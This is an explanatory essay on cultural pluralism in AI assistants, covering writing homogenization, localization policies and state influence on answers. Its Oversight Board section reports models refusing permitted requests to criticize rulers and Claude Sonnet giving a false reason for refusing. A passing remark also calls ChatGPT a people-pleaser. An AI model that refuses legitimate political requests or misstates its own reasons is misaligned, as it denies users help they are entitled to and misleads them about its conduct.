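An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or a significant part of the population would agree with it, though they allow further restrictions, such as for safety. The guest with the swollen feet doesn't need a range of opinions, but the Londoner with the job offer might, since she could learn from the different ways other people have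 combined a career elsewhere with duties at home.

This approach is riskier for the woman who rejects the match. Many people may agree that she should marry him and wait for her feelings to grow, so the assistant would treat that advice as reasonable and present it as equal to her own view. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined range of reasonable answers can create a false balance. Since she has already decided not to marry him, an assistant could avoid much of this problem by presenting a range of ways to refuse or delay.

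A steerably pluralistic model faithfully follows a viewpoint that someone specifies. The guest can use this to ask how her hosts would see the matter. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both adapting to a culture and adapting to a particular user as steerable pluralism, so steerability can't settle the dispute over the marriage. An assistant that followed the family's values and one that followed the daughter's would both be steerable, yet they would give her opposite advice. Someone still has to choose the viewpoint. The Londoner could ask for the case her mother would make and then the one her friends would make, as long as the assistant doesn't choose between them for her because of her surname.

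A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write this as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where *P* with the subscript *M* is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and *P* with the subscript *H* is the share of people in group *g* who give it. This is useful for simulating a survey but makes for strange advice. If 70 percent of a population would tell the woman to accept the match, the model would tell seven out of ten women in her position to accept and three to refuse, and chance would decide which. The guest would likewise get an answer about her shoes by lottery. A better use of the same information would be to tell the Londoner how opinion is divided among people with backgrounds like hers, though the PACT results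 suggest that models don't know this very well.

Matching a whole population can also hide large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80 percent of people prefer option A and one in which 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly puts overall support at 50 percent. If the groups were parents and their grown children, a model could match national opinion on arranged marriage while attributing the parents' views to the children.

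Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that clearly stated which kind of pluralism they targeted and which people they compared a model with. Only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of those examined the range of views within particular countries or subgroups. There is therefore very little evidence on whether assistants can show such a range to the Londoner, who would benefit most from seeing it.

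### What people living between cultures want

Nourian, Callis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI*, surveyed 60 students and interviewed 14. Of the 56 who had used AI to adapt to life in America, 82 percent had used it for social, cultural or language problems. Their satisfaction with this help averaged 3.49 out of 5, the lowest of the four areas in the survey. Several students liked being able to ask an assistant basic questions without annoying anyone or looking foolish.

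The students disagreed about how much their background should matter. One said that an assistant "should know where you're coming from", because countries work so differently. Another stressed adapting to the host country, saying "in Rome, be a Roman". A Chinese-speaking student felt that AI expressed emotion better in Chinese, but found DeepSeek's replies "condescending, patronizing, mansplaining", because they reminded the student of social dynamics in their home country instead of offering neutral support.

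Privacy affected what some students were willing to ask. One from India avoided long, personal conversations partly for fear that family at home might see them and find something that went against the family's expectations. A stored conversation could also be dangerous for a woman who is thinking of refusing a match, if her family saw it. Another student called ChatGPT "such a people-pleaser tool", a weakness to expect in an assistant that always sides with its user.

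Nourian and colleagues point out that such students may interpret one answer using three sets of norms: their home country's, the host country's and those built into the assistant. But the interviews can't show what the Londoner thinks. The 14 students interviewed had moved to the United States to study, whereas someone who grew up with two cultures may not think of either as foreign. Most of the students also spoke fluent English, and six came from India.

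In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), participants were tired of correcting chatbots' assumptions and wanted more deliberate questions about their cultural and economic background. One proposed a page like the form patients fill in at a first medical visit. A team developed the idea using the example of a young adult who wants advice on coming out to family. Good advice in that situation may depend on who already knows and who pays the rent.

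Such a form would let users describe themselves instead of leaving the assistant to guess, but their answers shouldn't be permanent. The same student may want to follow her hosts' customs at dinner in Ohio and her mother's on the phone an hour later.

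## How an assistant's style spreads to the people who use it

People may adapt to an assistant that doesn't fit them. Someone who accepts its drafts every day may start to write like it, and if millions of people accept similar drafts, they may start to write like one another. Homogenization means that people who use the same system come to write or think more alike.

Saying that an assistant's style spreads can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. Suppose a Japanese employee has an AI assistant draft an email to her boss, and the draft leaves out the apology she would normally start with. If she sends it, one text has changed. If she later leaves the apology out of emails she writes on her own, her habits have changed. If her colleagues stop expecting apologies and new employees never learn to make them, the culture of the office has changed.

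A short experiment can detect whether an assistant changes the texts people write with it. To detect a change in someone's habits, researchers have to take the assistant away and see how that person writes without it. If the wider culture has changed, the change should also be visible among people who never use an assistant. Some researchers use "homogenization" only for the change in texts. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), for instance, defines it as reduced diversity across users' outputs.

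### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025; first posted in 2024) describes an early experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o. These appeared in gray after the writer's own words, as in many email programs, and the writer could press a key to accept one. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

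On average, Indian participants accepted 25 percent of the suggestions in a task, and American participants accepted 19 percent. The model's words made up 53 percent of the Indian participants' texts and 42 percent of the American participants' texts.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, but the evidence for this is weak. Suggestions cut the average writing time from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans, and the savings did not differ significantly. The American advantage appears only when the researchers divide writing speed by the number of accepted suggestions, which lowers the score of people who accept more of them. Suppose two people write 0.30 words per second unaided and each suggestion adds 0.05. The one who accepts two suggestions reaches 0.40, or 0.20 per suggestion, while the one who accepts four reaches 0.50, or only 0.125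 per suggestion, even though each suggestion helped them equally. The researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The evidence for a change in style is better. The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content and style, and compared texts on the same topic by cosine similarity:

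$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Either group's writing could have shifted, so the researchers also compared each group's aided texts with the other group's unaided ones. Suggestions brought Indians' texts closer to Americans' unaided texts by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' texts closer to Indians' unaided texts by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the researchers report no test of the difference between them, so the evidence that Indians' writing shifted more is weaker than the evidence that the two groups' writing became more similar.

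They also trained a simple classifier to tell from the embedding which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 percent on unaided texts to 83.5 percent on aided ones. For the emails, which were unlikely to mention things like Diwali or biryani, it fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, only slightly better than the 55 percent it would have reached on the aided emails by always guessing "Indian". Corrected grammar does not explain this, since suggestions reduced errors about equally for writers from both countries.

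One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshiping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, called it "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any holiday. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose sushi as a favorite food, but three of the 36 with suggestions did.

### Emails to a Japanese or American boss

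The second experiment, from September 2026, used whole drafts. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees write three emails each to an imagined supervisor, in their own language. One asked for leave at short notice to attend a friend's wedding, one objected to a change in how a project collected data, and one turned down extra work. Everyone wrote the first email without a draft. For the other two, they could click a button to get a draft, one direct and one deferential, and edit it freely. The researchers varied the order of the emails and which draft went with which email.

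The anthropologist Edward Hall distinguished low-context communication, in which people put their meaning into words, from high-context communication, in which they leave much of it to the situation and the relationship. To measure this difference, the researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as hedges, apologies, thanks and phrases that make it easy to refuse, per 100 words. For example, they counted a marker in "Would it be possible to reconsider the timing of the change?" but not in "Please reconsider the timing of the change."

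Without a draft, the Japanese used significantly more markers than the Americans. These are the average changes from each person's unaided email, in markers per 100 words:

| | Direct draft | Deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| Americans | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Across both groups, the direct draft lowered the count by 2.09 and the deferential one raised it by 2.60. The drafts supplied 87 to 95 percent of the words in the final emails. Among Japanese participants, that share was slightly lower with the direct draft (87 percent) than with the deferential one (90 percent), while among Americans it was about 94 percent with either.

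Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with a person's culture. But the same pattern would appear if everyone simply kept most of whatever they were given. Suppose a draft has *d* markers per 100 words, the writer would normally use *b*, and the writer keeps a share *k* of the draft. The change is then roughly

$$k\,d + (1-k)\,b - b = k\,(d - b)$$

In an example with invented numbers, a draft has 10 markers, and every writer moves 90 percent of the way from their usual number to 10. A Japanese writer who normally uses 9 moves up by 0.9 and an American who normally uses 5 moves up by 4.5, although both are equally open to influence. Their emails end up with almost the same number of markers, 9.9 and 9.5.

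The researchers' statistical model supports this reading. After allowing for country, scenario and other factors, each extra marker in a person's unaided email predicted only about 0.07 extra markers in the aided one, so the aided email kept hardly any of the writer's usual style. The relationship is weak partly because of noise, since the two emails were about different situations.

The effect on the Americans is important because most studies test only whether American models westernize everyone else. Americans who were given a deferential draft sent their supervisors apologies that few of them would have written themselves. If everybody used an assistant with Japanese manners, it would presumably spread those too. Everyone in this experiment also wrote in their first language, which makes it less likely that the Indians in the earlier study changed mainly because they were writing in a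 second one.

These shifts are probably larger than they would be in real offices. The researchers had three models write 54 drafts and picked pairs with the strongest contrast, to give the experiment its best chance of finding an effect. All the direct drafts they chose came from English prompts, and all the deferential ones came from Japanese prompts. The models averaged 10.5 markers when prompted in Japanese and 7.8 in English. An employee in Osaka who asks for a draft in Japanese would therefore be more likely to get one that resembles her own style, and −3.70 is closer to a worst case for her.

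Nobody sent the emails, so one that wasn't polite enough carried no risk. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) warns that people in experiments may accept the first suggestion just to finish quickly, a concern that applies to both studies. The email analysis also left out anyone who didn't ask for both drafts. That removed 3 of 89 Japanese participants but 50 of 139 Americans, some of whom said writing for themselves felt more genuine. The American results therefore describe only Americans who were willing to use drafts.

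### Whether the change outlasts the assistant

Neither experiment tested how people write afterwards. The best evidence on habits comes from speech, where nobody can paste in a model's words. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since updated with data up to April 2026) analyzes transcripts of 737,083 hours of unscripted English podcasts. It compares each word that ChatGPT favors with a mix of words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, weighted to match the favored word's trend before ChatGPT's release. In podcasts on science and technology, "delve" was about 44 percent more frequent than its comparison 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

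Speakers could have picked up these words from ChatGPT, from text it had helped write or from one another. An experiment with 496 people, also by Yakura and colleagues, tested the first of these routes alone. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". They then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures aloud, without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed the pattern. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, so the effect is not specific to chatbots, and a three-minute delay is much too short to show that a habit had formed.

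Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested people after a longer gap. Their 61 students did creative tasks for a week, and 31 of them had ChatGPT's help on the middle five days. A month later, everyone thought of uses for a sponge without help. The average similarity between ideas was 0.39 among those who had used ChatGPT and 0.33 among the others, although the groups had started at the same level. The study was small and measured ideas, so it doesn't show that anyone kept a foreign style of writing. No experiment seems to have given people culturally mismatched drafts for months and then taken them away.

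### Changes in whole populations

Researchers have looked for wider changes mainly by counting words. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had a version of GPT-4.1 complete news sentences from before ChatGPT's release and listed the words it used far more than the journalists had. In 26 of the 34 languages, the top 20 such words became more common in later news. Across all the languages, their use rose by a mean of 15.1 percent, while the use of words that the model and the journalists had used equally fell by 4.5 percent. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the words the model overused in 24 languages, some of them unrelated. An assistant therefore makes some of the same word choices in many languages. It isn't clear from Juzek's figures whether journalists' own habits changed or newspapers printed text that a model had written.

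The spread is also uneven. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, examined 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. Use of 56 words that models overuse rose about 14 percent above its earlier trend. Relative to comparison words, it rose 29 percent on the third of sites where people edited their answers least, and not at all on the third where they edited most. Careful editing may have removed the words on the most-edited sites, or people there may have used models less, but it is unclear which because nobody knows who used a model.

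A shared new word doesn't necessarily make writing less varied overall. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) measures variety more directly and reports that scientific preprints and Reddit posts differed less in linguistic complexity after ChatGPT's release, with weaker evidence for local news. This is still far from showing that a culture has changed, and nobody has yet shown, for example, that Japanese offices expect fewer apologies because of AI.

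### The charge of cultural imposition

Many critics nevertheless expect such changes, and their argument has four premises: a shared assistant's default favors some cultures over others; people keep most of what it writes; the effect lasts, and accumulates across millions of users; and users never chose it. If all four are true, the assistant imposes one culture on people who have others.

Agarwal and colleagues go further and call their results concrete evidence of "AI colonialism". By this they mean that Western companies profit from the data and cheap labor of poorer countries, build products around Western norms, and sell those products back to the same countries. They also fear "cognitive imperialism", in which people who constantly see one culture's way of writing come to think in its terms and regard their own culture as inferior.

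The premise about defaults is well supported, at least for models' lean toward self-expression and individual choice in English. But defaults vary with the language of the prompt, as the Japanese drafts illustrate. Experiments give strong evidence that people keep what they are given, though little was at stake in them. The premise that the effect lasts has some support for single words and almost none for manners or values. The whole argument depends on this premise, because if people's writing changed only while they used the assistant, their culture would stay largely intact.

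Whether users chose the style depends on the product. Some web browsers turn on autocomplete by default, and users can't tell the model how to write as they could in a chat. In the email experiment, people had to ask for a draft, and many Americans declined. But those who asked for one didn't necessarily choose its style, and the people who played the picture game mostly didn't notice what they were picking up.

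The word "colonialism" adds a claim about power that no writing experiment can test. Nobody can learn from a 50-word essay about biryani who owns the model or who labeled its training data for low pay. The effect on Americans suggests that homogenization can run in any direction, so the charge of colonialism has to depend on who makes the assistants people use. Agarwal and colleagues make this point, observing that a few large Western companies own the mainstream models. A reader could accept either their complaint about ownership or the claim that AI is changing Indian culture without accepting the other.

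### Borrowing and wanting the foreign style

One objection is that cultures have always borrowed from one another. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose Christmas as their favorite festival, and for a Christian family in Kerala it isn't foreign. Sakai and colleagues agree that it is normal for norms to change. Protecting a culture from every outside influence would be another way of treating people as specimens of a group.

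The objection works against anyone who thinks change is bad in itself, but less well against a worry about how the change happens. When two people talk, each can influence the other, and a community can see which neighbors it is borrowing from. Yakura and colleagues compare AI to a hub because many people talk to a few systems. In their simulation, a word spread much further from a committed hub than from an equally committed ordinary speaker, and reached people who never talked to the hub. People can still reject what they have borrowed. By the last months of the podcast data, "delve" had fallen about 15 percent below its comparison in science and technology, after it had become known as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, remained elevated.

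Another objection is that some users want the foreign style. In the email experiment, 19 percent of the Japanese and 22 percent of the Americans thought the draft in the other culture's style was more natural. Scientists who publish in English have a more practical reason for wanting it. According to *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025), researchers from Africa, East Asia, India and Muslim countries are more inclined than Western Europeans to have GPT revise their writing comprehensively.

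*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 5.65 million articles with at least one author from a non-English-speaking country. By 2024, articles with signs of AI assistance had become 0.4 percent more similar to American articles, relative to articles without such signs. The shift is small, but similarity was already high. The shift was largest for teams from a single country whose language is far from English, and in less prestigious journals, where authors have probably had the least help with their English. This benefits a chemist in Seoul whom reviewers used to mark down for awkward phrasing, and it would be patronizing to tell her to preserve her cultural voice.

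Still, wanting to sound American in a journal doesn't mean she wants to in a letter to her aunt, and she may want it in the journal only because reviewers reward it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each writer gains clarity by conforming but loses some distinctiveness, which other people also value. Because writers ignore that loss to others, they can conform more than is best for everyone, even though each chooses freely. The result depends on how much people value one another's distinctiveness, which the model assumes and doesn't measure.

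### The training data loop

Agarwal and colleagues also fear that the process could reinforce itself. If Indians accept American suggestions, more of the text online will sound American, and the next models trained on that text will lean further toward America. *Technohybridism* (2026) separates this technical loop from a social one that needs no retraining, in which people pick up machine-made phrases from each other's writing.

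It isn't obvious that retraining would make things worse. Thejaswi and colleagues describe each writer by a preferred style *r* and a strength λ, between 0 and 1, with which the assistant pulls the writer toward its own style. If λ is below 1 and the same for everyone, and developers keep retraining the assistant on what its users write, writers and assistant settle at

$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\,q, \qquad q = \sum_i w_i\,r_i$$

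where *p* is how a writer ends up writing, *q* is the assistant's final style, and *w* is each writer's share of the training text. The assistant's original style has dropped out of the formula.

Suppose an American prefers to make 20 percent of her requests indirectly, a Japanese colleague prefers 60 percent, and λ is 0.5. If the assistant stays fixed at 10 percent, they end up at 15 and 35 percent. If developers retrain it equally on both people's text, it moves to 40 percent, and they end up at 30 and 50. Either way, the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. Thejaswi and colleagues find that retraining moves the common norm without narrowing the spread any further. But if the American supplies 90 percent of the training text, the assistant settles at 24 percent, so groups that write less online still have less influence.

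This fairly reassuring result assumes that people's preferred styles never change. If the Japanese writer comes to prefer the assistant's style, hers and the American's can keep converging. Whether the loop is dangerous therefore depends on the same unanswered question about lasting habits. In this model, an assistant that learns mainly from each user's own writing could preserve more variety. But *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) warns that personalizing an assistant may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

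Experiments show that a model trained indiscriminately on the output of earlier models loses the rarer parts of the original text, which would presumably include the styles of small communities. *Technohybridism* also cites work in which developers avoided this loss by adding generated text to the real text instead of replacing the real text with it. According to *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), the outcome also depends on what people choose to publish and what automatic filters remove. Chang adds that nobody has established how a model's loss of variety affects a community's own language, and that AI could also help people produce more text in minority languages.

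The closest thing to real-world evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who studied a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The range of concepts in users' own messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, as we would expect from a feedback loop, but in other cases it increased. The drops could also have happened because new versions attracted different users or tasks, and a narrower range of concepts isn't necessarily more American. No study has followed a cultural style from an assistant's draft into someone's writing, then into training data, and then into a later model's output.

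Developers can also interrupt the loop. GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than early models, even though the word had spread through the text available for training. However, an overused word is much easier to notice than a missing apology in a Japanese email.

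## Who decides what counts as local

Localization is deliberate, whereas AI companies presumably never intended to make emails in Osaka less apologetic. A company or a government decides how a product's language, manners or information should differ in a particular country. The company controls the training and the hidden instructions, while the government makes the law and may also be the customer. YAQIN's designers interviewed the kind of women they were building for, but a company that localizes an assistant for a whole country is more likely to negotiate with officials.

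### A state's preferences and a population's culture

Many Thais revere their king, so an assistant that writes about him respectfully in Thai is following a common custom. Insulting the king is also a crime in Thailand. An assistant that refuses to help anyone criticize him is in effect enforcing that law, even against Thais who want to change it. Because the custom and the law both discourage insulting the king, a government can easily present the refusal as respect for its people's culture.

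Such a claim is hard to check. Where criticism is a crime, people have good reason to be careful in surveys, so high approval of a ruler may partly reflect fear. They have the same reason to be careful in what they publish, and models learn from that text.

A population can also be more mixed than its official culture. Most residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreign citizens, many of them from South Asia. An assistant that speaks the Emirati dialect and follows Emirati etiquette may fit the state's idea of the country, but a nurse from Kerala working in Dubai might find it of little use.

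Some states regulate AI answers directly. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The paper distinguishes this censorship from the biases a model picks up from a society's texts. Elected governments have a better claim to represent their people, but they also try to influence answers. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy against AI companies covertly training models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). To enforce such a policy, officials would have to decide which answers are distorted.

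### OpenAI's rules for local versions

OpenAI published its position in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* on February 6, 2026. It assumes that few countries can build a leading model themselves and that most would rather adapt one. Through its OpenAI for Countries program, the company is exploring localized versions of its global model with governments. It wants these to speak local languages with local accents, respect local laws, and reflect cultural norms and values.

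OpenAI also sets limits, some of which apply to every product. It will not allow anyone to use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. Other limits apply to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In those, localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law forces OpenAI to omit information, each answer has to state what type is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT also has to identify any information OpenAI has added.

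Suppose a country bans criticism of its founding president, and a student there asks ChatGPT why he resigned. Under these rules, ChatGPT could answer in the local dialect and use his honorific title, but it couldn't claim he retired for his health if protests had forced him out. If the law required it to leave out the protests, it would have to tell the student it had omitted some political information for legal reasons. She would still get an unbalanced account, but she would know something was missing and could look for it elsewhere.

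The rules work better for facts than for advice. When the father asks when his son should move out, facts alone can't settle the question. Leaving the decision to the household instead of the son changes more than the tone of the answer. OpenAI wants local versions to reflect local values, but it doesn't explain whether they may change their advice in this way.

A model can also favor a government through emphasis, by describing its successes at length and its critics in half a sentence, without adding or omitting any facts. The rule about balance forbids this in ChatGPT, but the notices wouldn't reveal it if it happened.

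The *Model Spec* is more explicit about the exceptions. It ranks instructions by authority. The lowest rank is "guidelines", which context alone can override. Under the October 2025 version, localization must never override anything ranked above a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February statement repeats the rule without this exception, though the promise to disclose legal omissions implies it. OpenAI only encourages outside developers and organizations with ChatGPT subscriptions to keep the promises it makes to consumers. It reasons that the promises may not make sense in every case and that people can always use the ordinary ChatGPT instead.

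OpenAI updated the Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, among other things. None of these changes is about localization, so these rules probably still apply.

Other developers seem to have published less on the subject. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, describes several companies' rules in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users not to break local laws. Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and its original constitution refers to human rights, as do Google's AI Principles. xAI aims to "maximize" users' control. Anthropic's even-handedness resembles OpenAI's rule about balance, but as the Board describes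 them, none of these commitments specifies what a company may change for one country or how it will tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. The Board found it unclear what companies do when a local law conflicts with human rights.

### The UAE and Estonian versions

On the day OpenAI published its statement, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported for the news site Semafor that the company was working on a version for the UAE. Its partner was G42, an AI conglomerate. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser. OpenAI confirmed only a small part of the story:

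| What Semafor reported | Who said so |
|---|---|
| The special version is for the government's own use | OpenAI officials |
| OpenAI is adapting it to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions | People familiar with the matter |
| The UAE hopes it will follow the monarchy's political line | One person who worked on the project |
| The public will still get the global ChatGPT, with changes only where Emirati law prohibits content, and a notice when that happens | No source given |

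The claim about the political line is therefore one person's account of what the UAE wanted, and it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. Even the content restrictions were uncertain, because the parties were still working out the details.

But the one confirmed fact matters a lot because of the exceptions in the *Model Spec*. If OpenAI treats the government as an outside developer or a subscribing organization, the promises about balance and disclosure become optional, and only the limits that apply to all products are binding. Those limits forbid manipulation, but OpenAI would have to judge whether promoting the monarchy's positions counts. OpenAI also has a financial interest in the relationship, since MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

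In November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI, covering government services, energy, investment and education, according to the Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). The emirate also launched a program that will first use AI to help check food imports, with officials making the final decisions. A senior official said the partnership had begun early in the year (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). It is unclear whether the special ChatGPT exists or is part of these agreements, and there seems to be no public record of any restrictions on it. The UAE has also continued to develop its own models. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports on Jais 3, a model for Arabic dialects from an Abu Dhabi university and the company Inception42.

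Estonia is a much less troubling case. OpenAI's February statement describes a pilot of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. Few people would object to a tutor that introduces fractions in the same order as Estonian schools. The curriculum is public, and voters can replace the government that sets it.

History lessons could be more contentious, because Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority and some families may disagree with the textbook about the Soviet period. The rule about the balance of facts would be most useful in those lessons. But the pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for educational institutions, so the rule may again be optional. OpenAI's statement gives no results from the pilot, so it doesn't show whether localization helps students.

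### A test of political criticism

To test whether laws against criticizing rulers affect people in other countries, the Oversight Board sent seven requests to ten models from six companies in March 2026. It wrote the requests in English and sent them from an Australian internet address. Two requests asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for text that satirized or justified violence.

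The targets were four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. Five of them, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively punish criticism of the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no laws against it or hardly enforce them. The Board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

The models refused 34 percent of the requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones. For opinions, they refused 41 percent in both groups, and they refused nearly all the violent requests. The gap for critical material varied greatly between models:

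| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

To allow for these differences, the Board fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

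$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + \beta R + u_{\text{model}} + u_{\text{place}} + u_{\text{target}}$$

Here *P* is the probability of a refusal, *R* is 1 for a restrictive place and 0 for a permissive one, and each *u* allows for more or fewer refusals than usual with a particular model, place or target. The estimate for β was 2.16, so the odds of refusal are about 8.6 times as high for a restrictive place as for a permissive one. The raw percentages give a factor of only 3.2, because they pool models that never refuse with models that often do. With only ten places, the factor of 8.6 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.

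The refusals follow the speech laws only loosely. Claude Sonnet wrote all five requested flyers against King Charles and none against the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused. But Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, even though Turkey also enforces its speech laws. Taiwan protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet refused 47.5 percent of the requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. A general caution about subjects sensitive in China would explain this better than Taiwan's own laws.

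Concern for the user's safety might also explain the refusals. The Board emphasizes that the requests came from Australia, but a model normally doesn't have that information. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in, for example, Thailand, so a model could reasonably infer that the user was about to hand out flyers in Bangkok and might go to prison for it. The limerick request gave no such hint, and most models refused it less often.

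The opinions also seem to reflect concern for safety. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57 percent of the answers mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 percent for permissive places. Safety is a weaker excuse for the answers from DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered all 60 opinion questions about China's leaders and institutions favorably, including questions about whether they had done a good job.

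The Board worries about a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants a flyer about events in China, but none of its requests mentioned Brisbane. A better test would specify in the requests that the protest was in Australia and check whether the models still refused. The results still show that English speakers who don't give their location get less help from several models when they want to criticize a repressive ruler. Companies that build products on those models may unknowingly pass on the restriction.

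Users may not recognize the restriction either. When Claude Sonnet refused to write a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, it claimed it could not criticize any specific political leader, though it had criticized others. The Board recommends that companies tell users when a country's law or a government request has affected an answer, and name the country. OpenAI has made a similar promise for ChatGPT, but it covers only omissions the company knows about. Users can't rely on a model to report that it is avoiding a subject if it learned to do so from its training text.

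### Answers about China in Chinese and English

While the Board asked only in English, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared answers in different languages. The paper argues that governments already influence models by controlling the media the models learn from. No single part of the study proves this, so the argument depends on how the parts fit together.

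The researchers first collected articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then looked for closely matching text in a public training collection. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia in the collection. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of the text in place.

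They then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on more Chinese text. After it trained on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than before almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages also made its answers more favorable, but less so.

This comparison helps separate the state's views from the population's. If people who write in Chinese think better of their government than people who write in English, a more favorable answer in Chinese might reflect popular opinion. The result for ordinary web pages suggests this could be part of the explanation, and the stronger effect of the scripted articles suggests the state's wording adds to it. Because China also censors criticism, even the ordinary pages don't show what people would write if they were free to.

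For commercial models, the researchers could only compare outputs. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine assistants choose the more favorable answer without knowing which was which. The assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and about half the time for other questions. The pattern was similar for real users' questions, with another model as the judge.

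The influence also reaches people who use the language in other countries. Someone in Toronto who asks in Chinese about the Communist Party is likely to get a more favorable answer than a neighbor who asks in English, though Chinese law applies to neither. In the experiment with Llama, training on scripted articles in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, also affected answers in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The effect was smaller in Japanese and smaller still in Korean.

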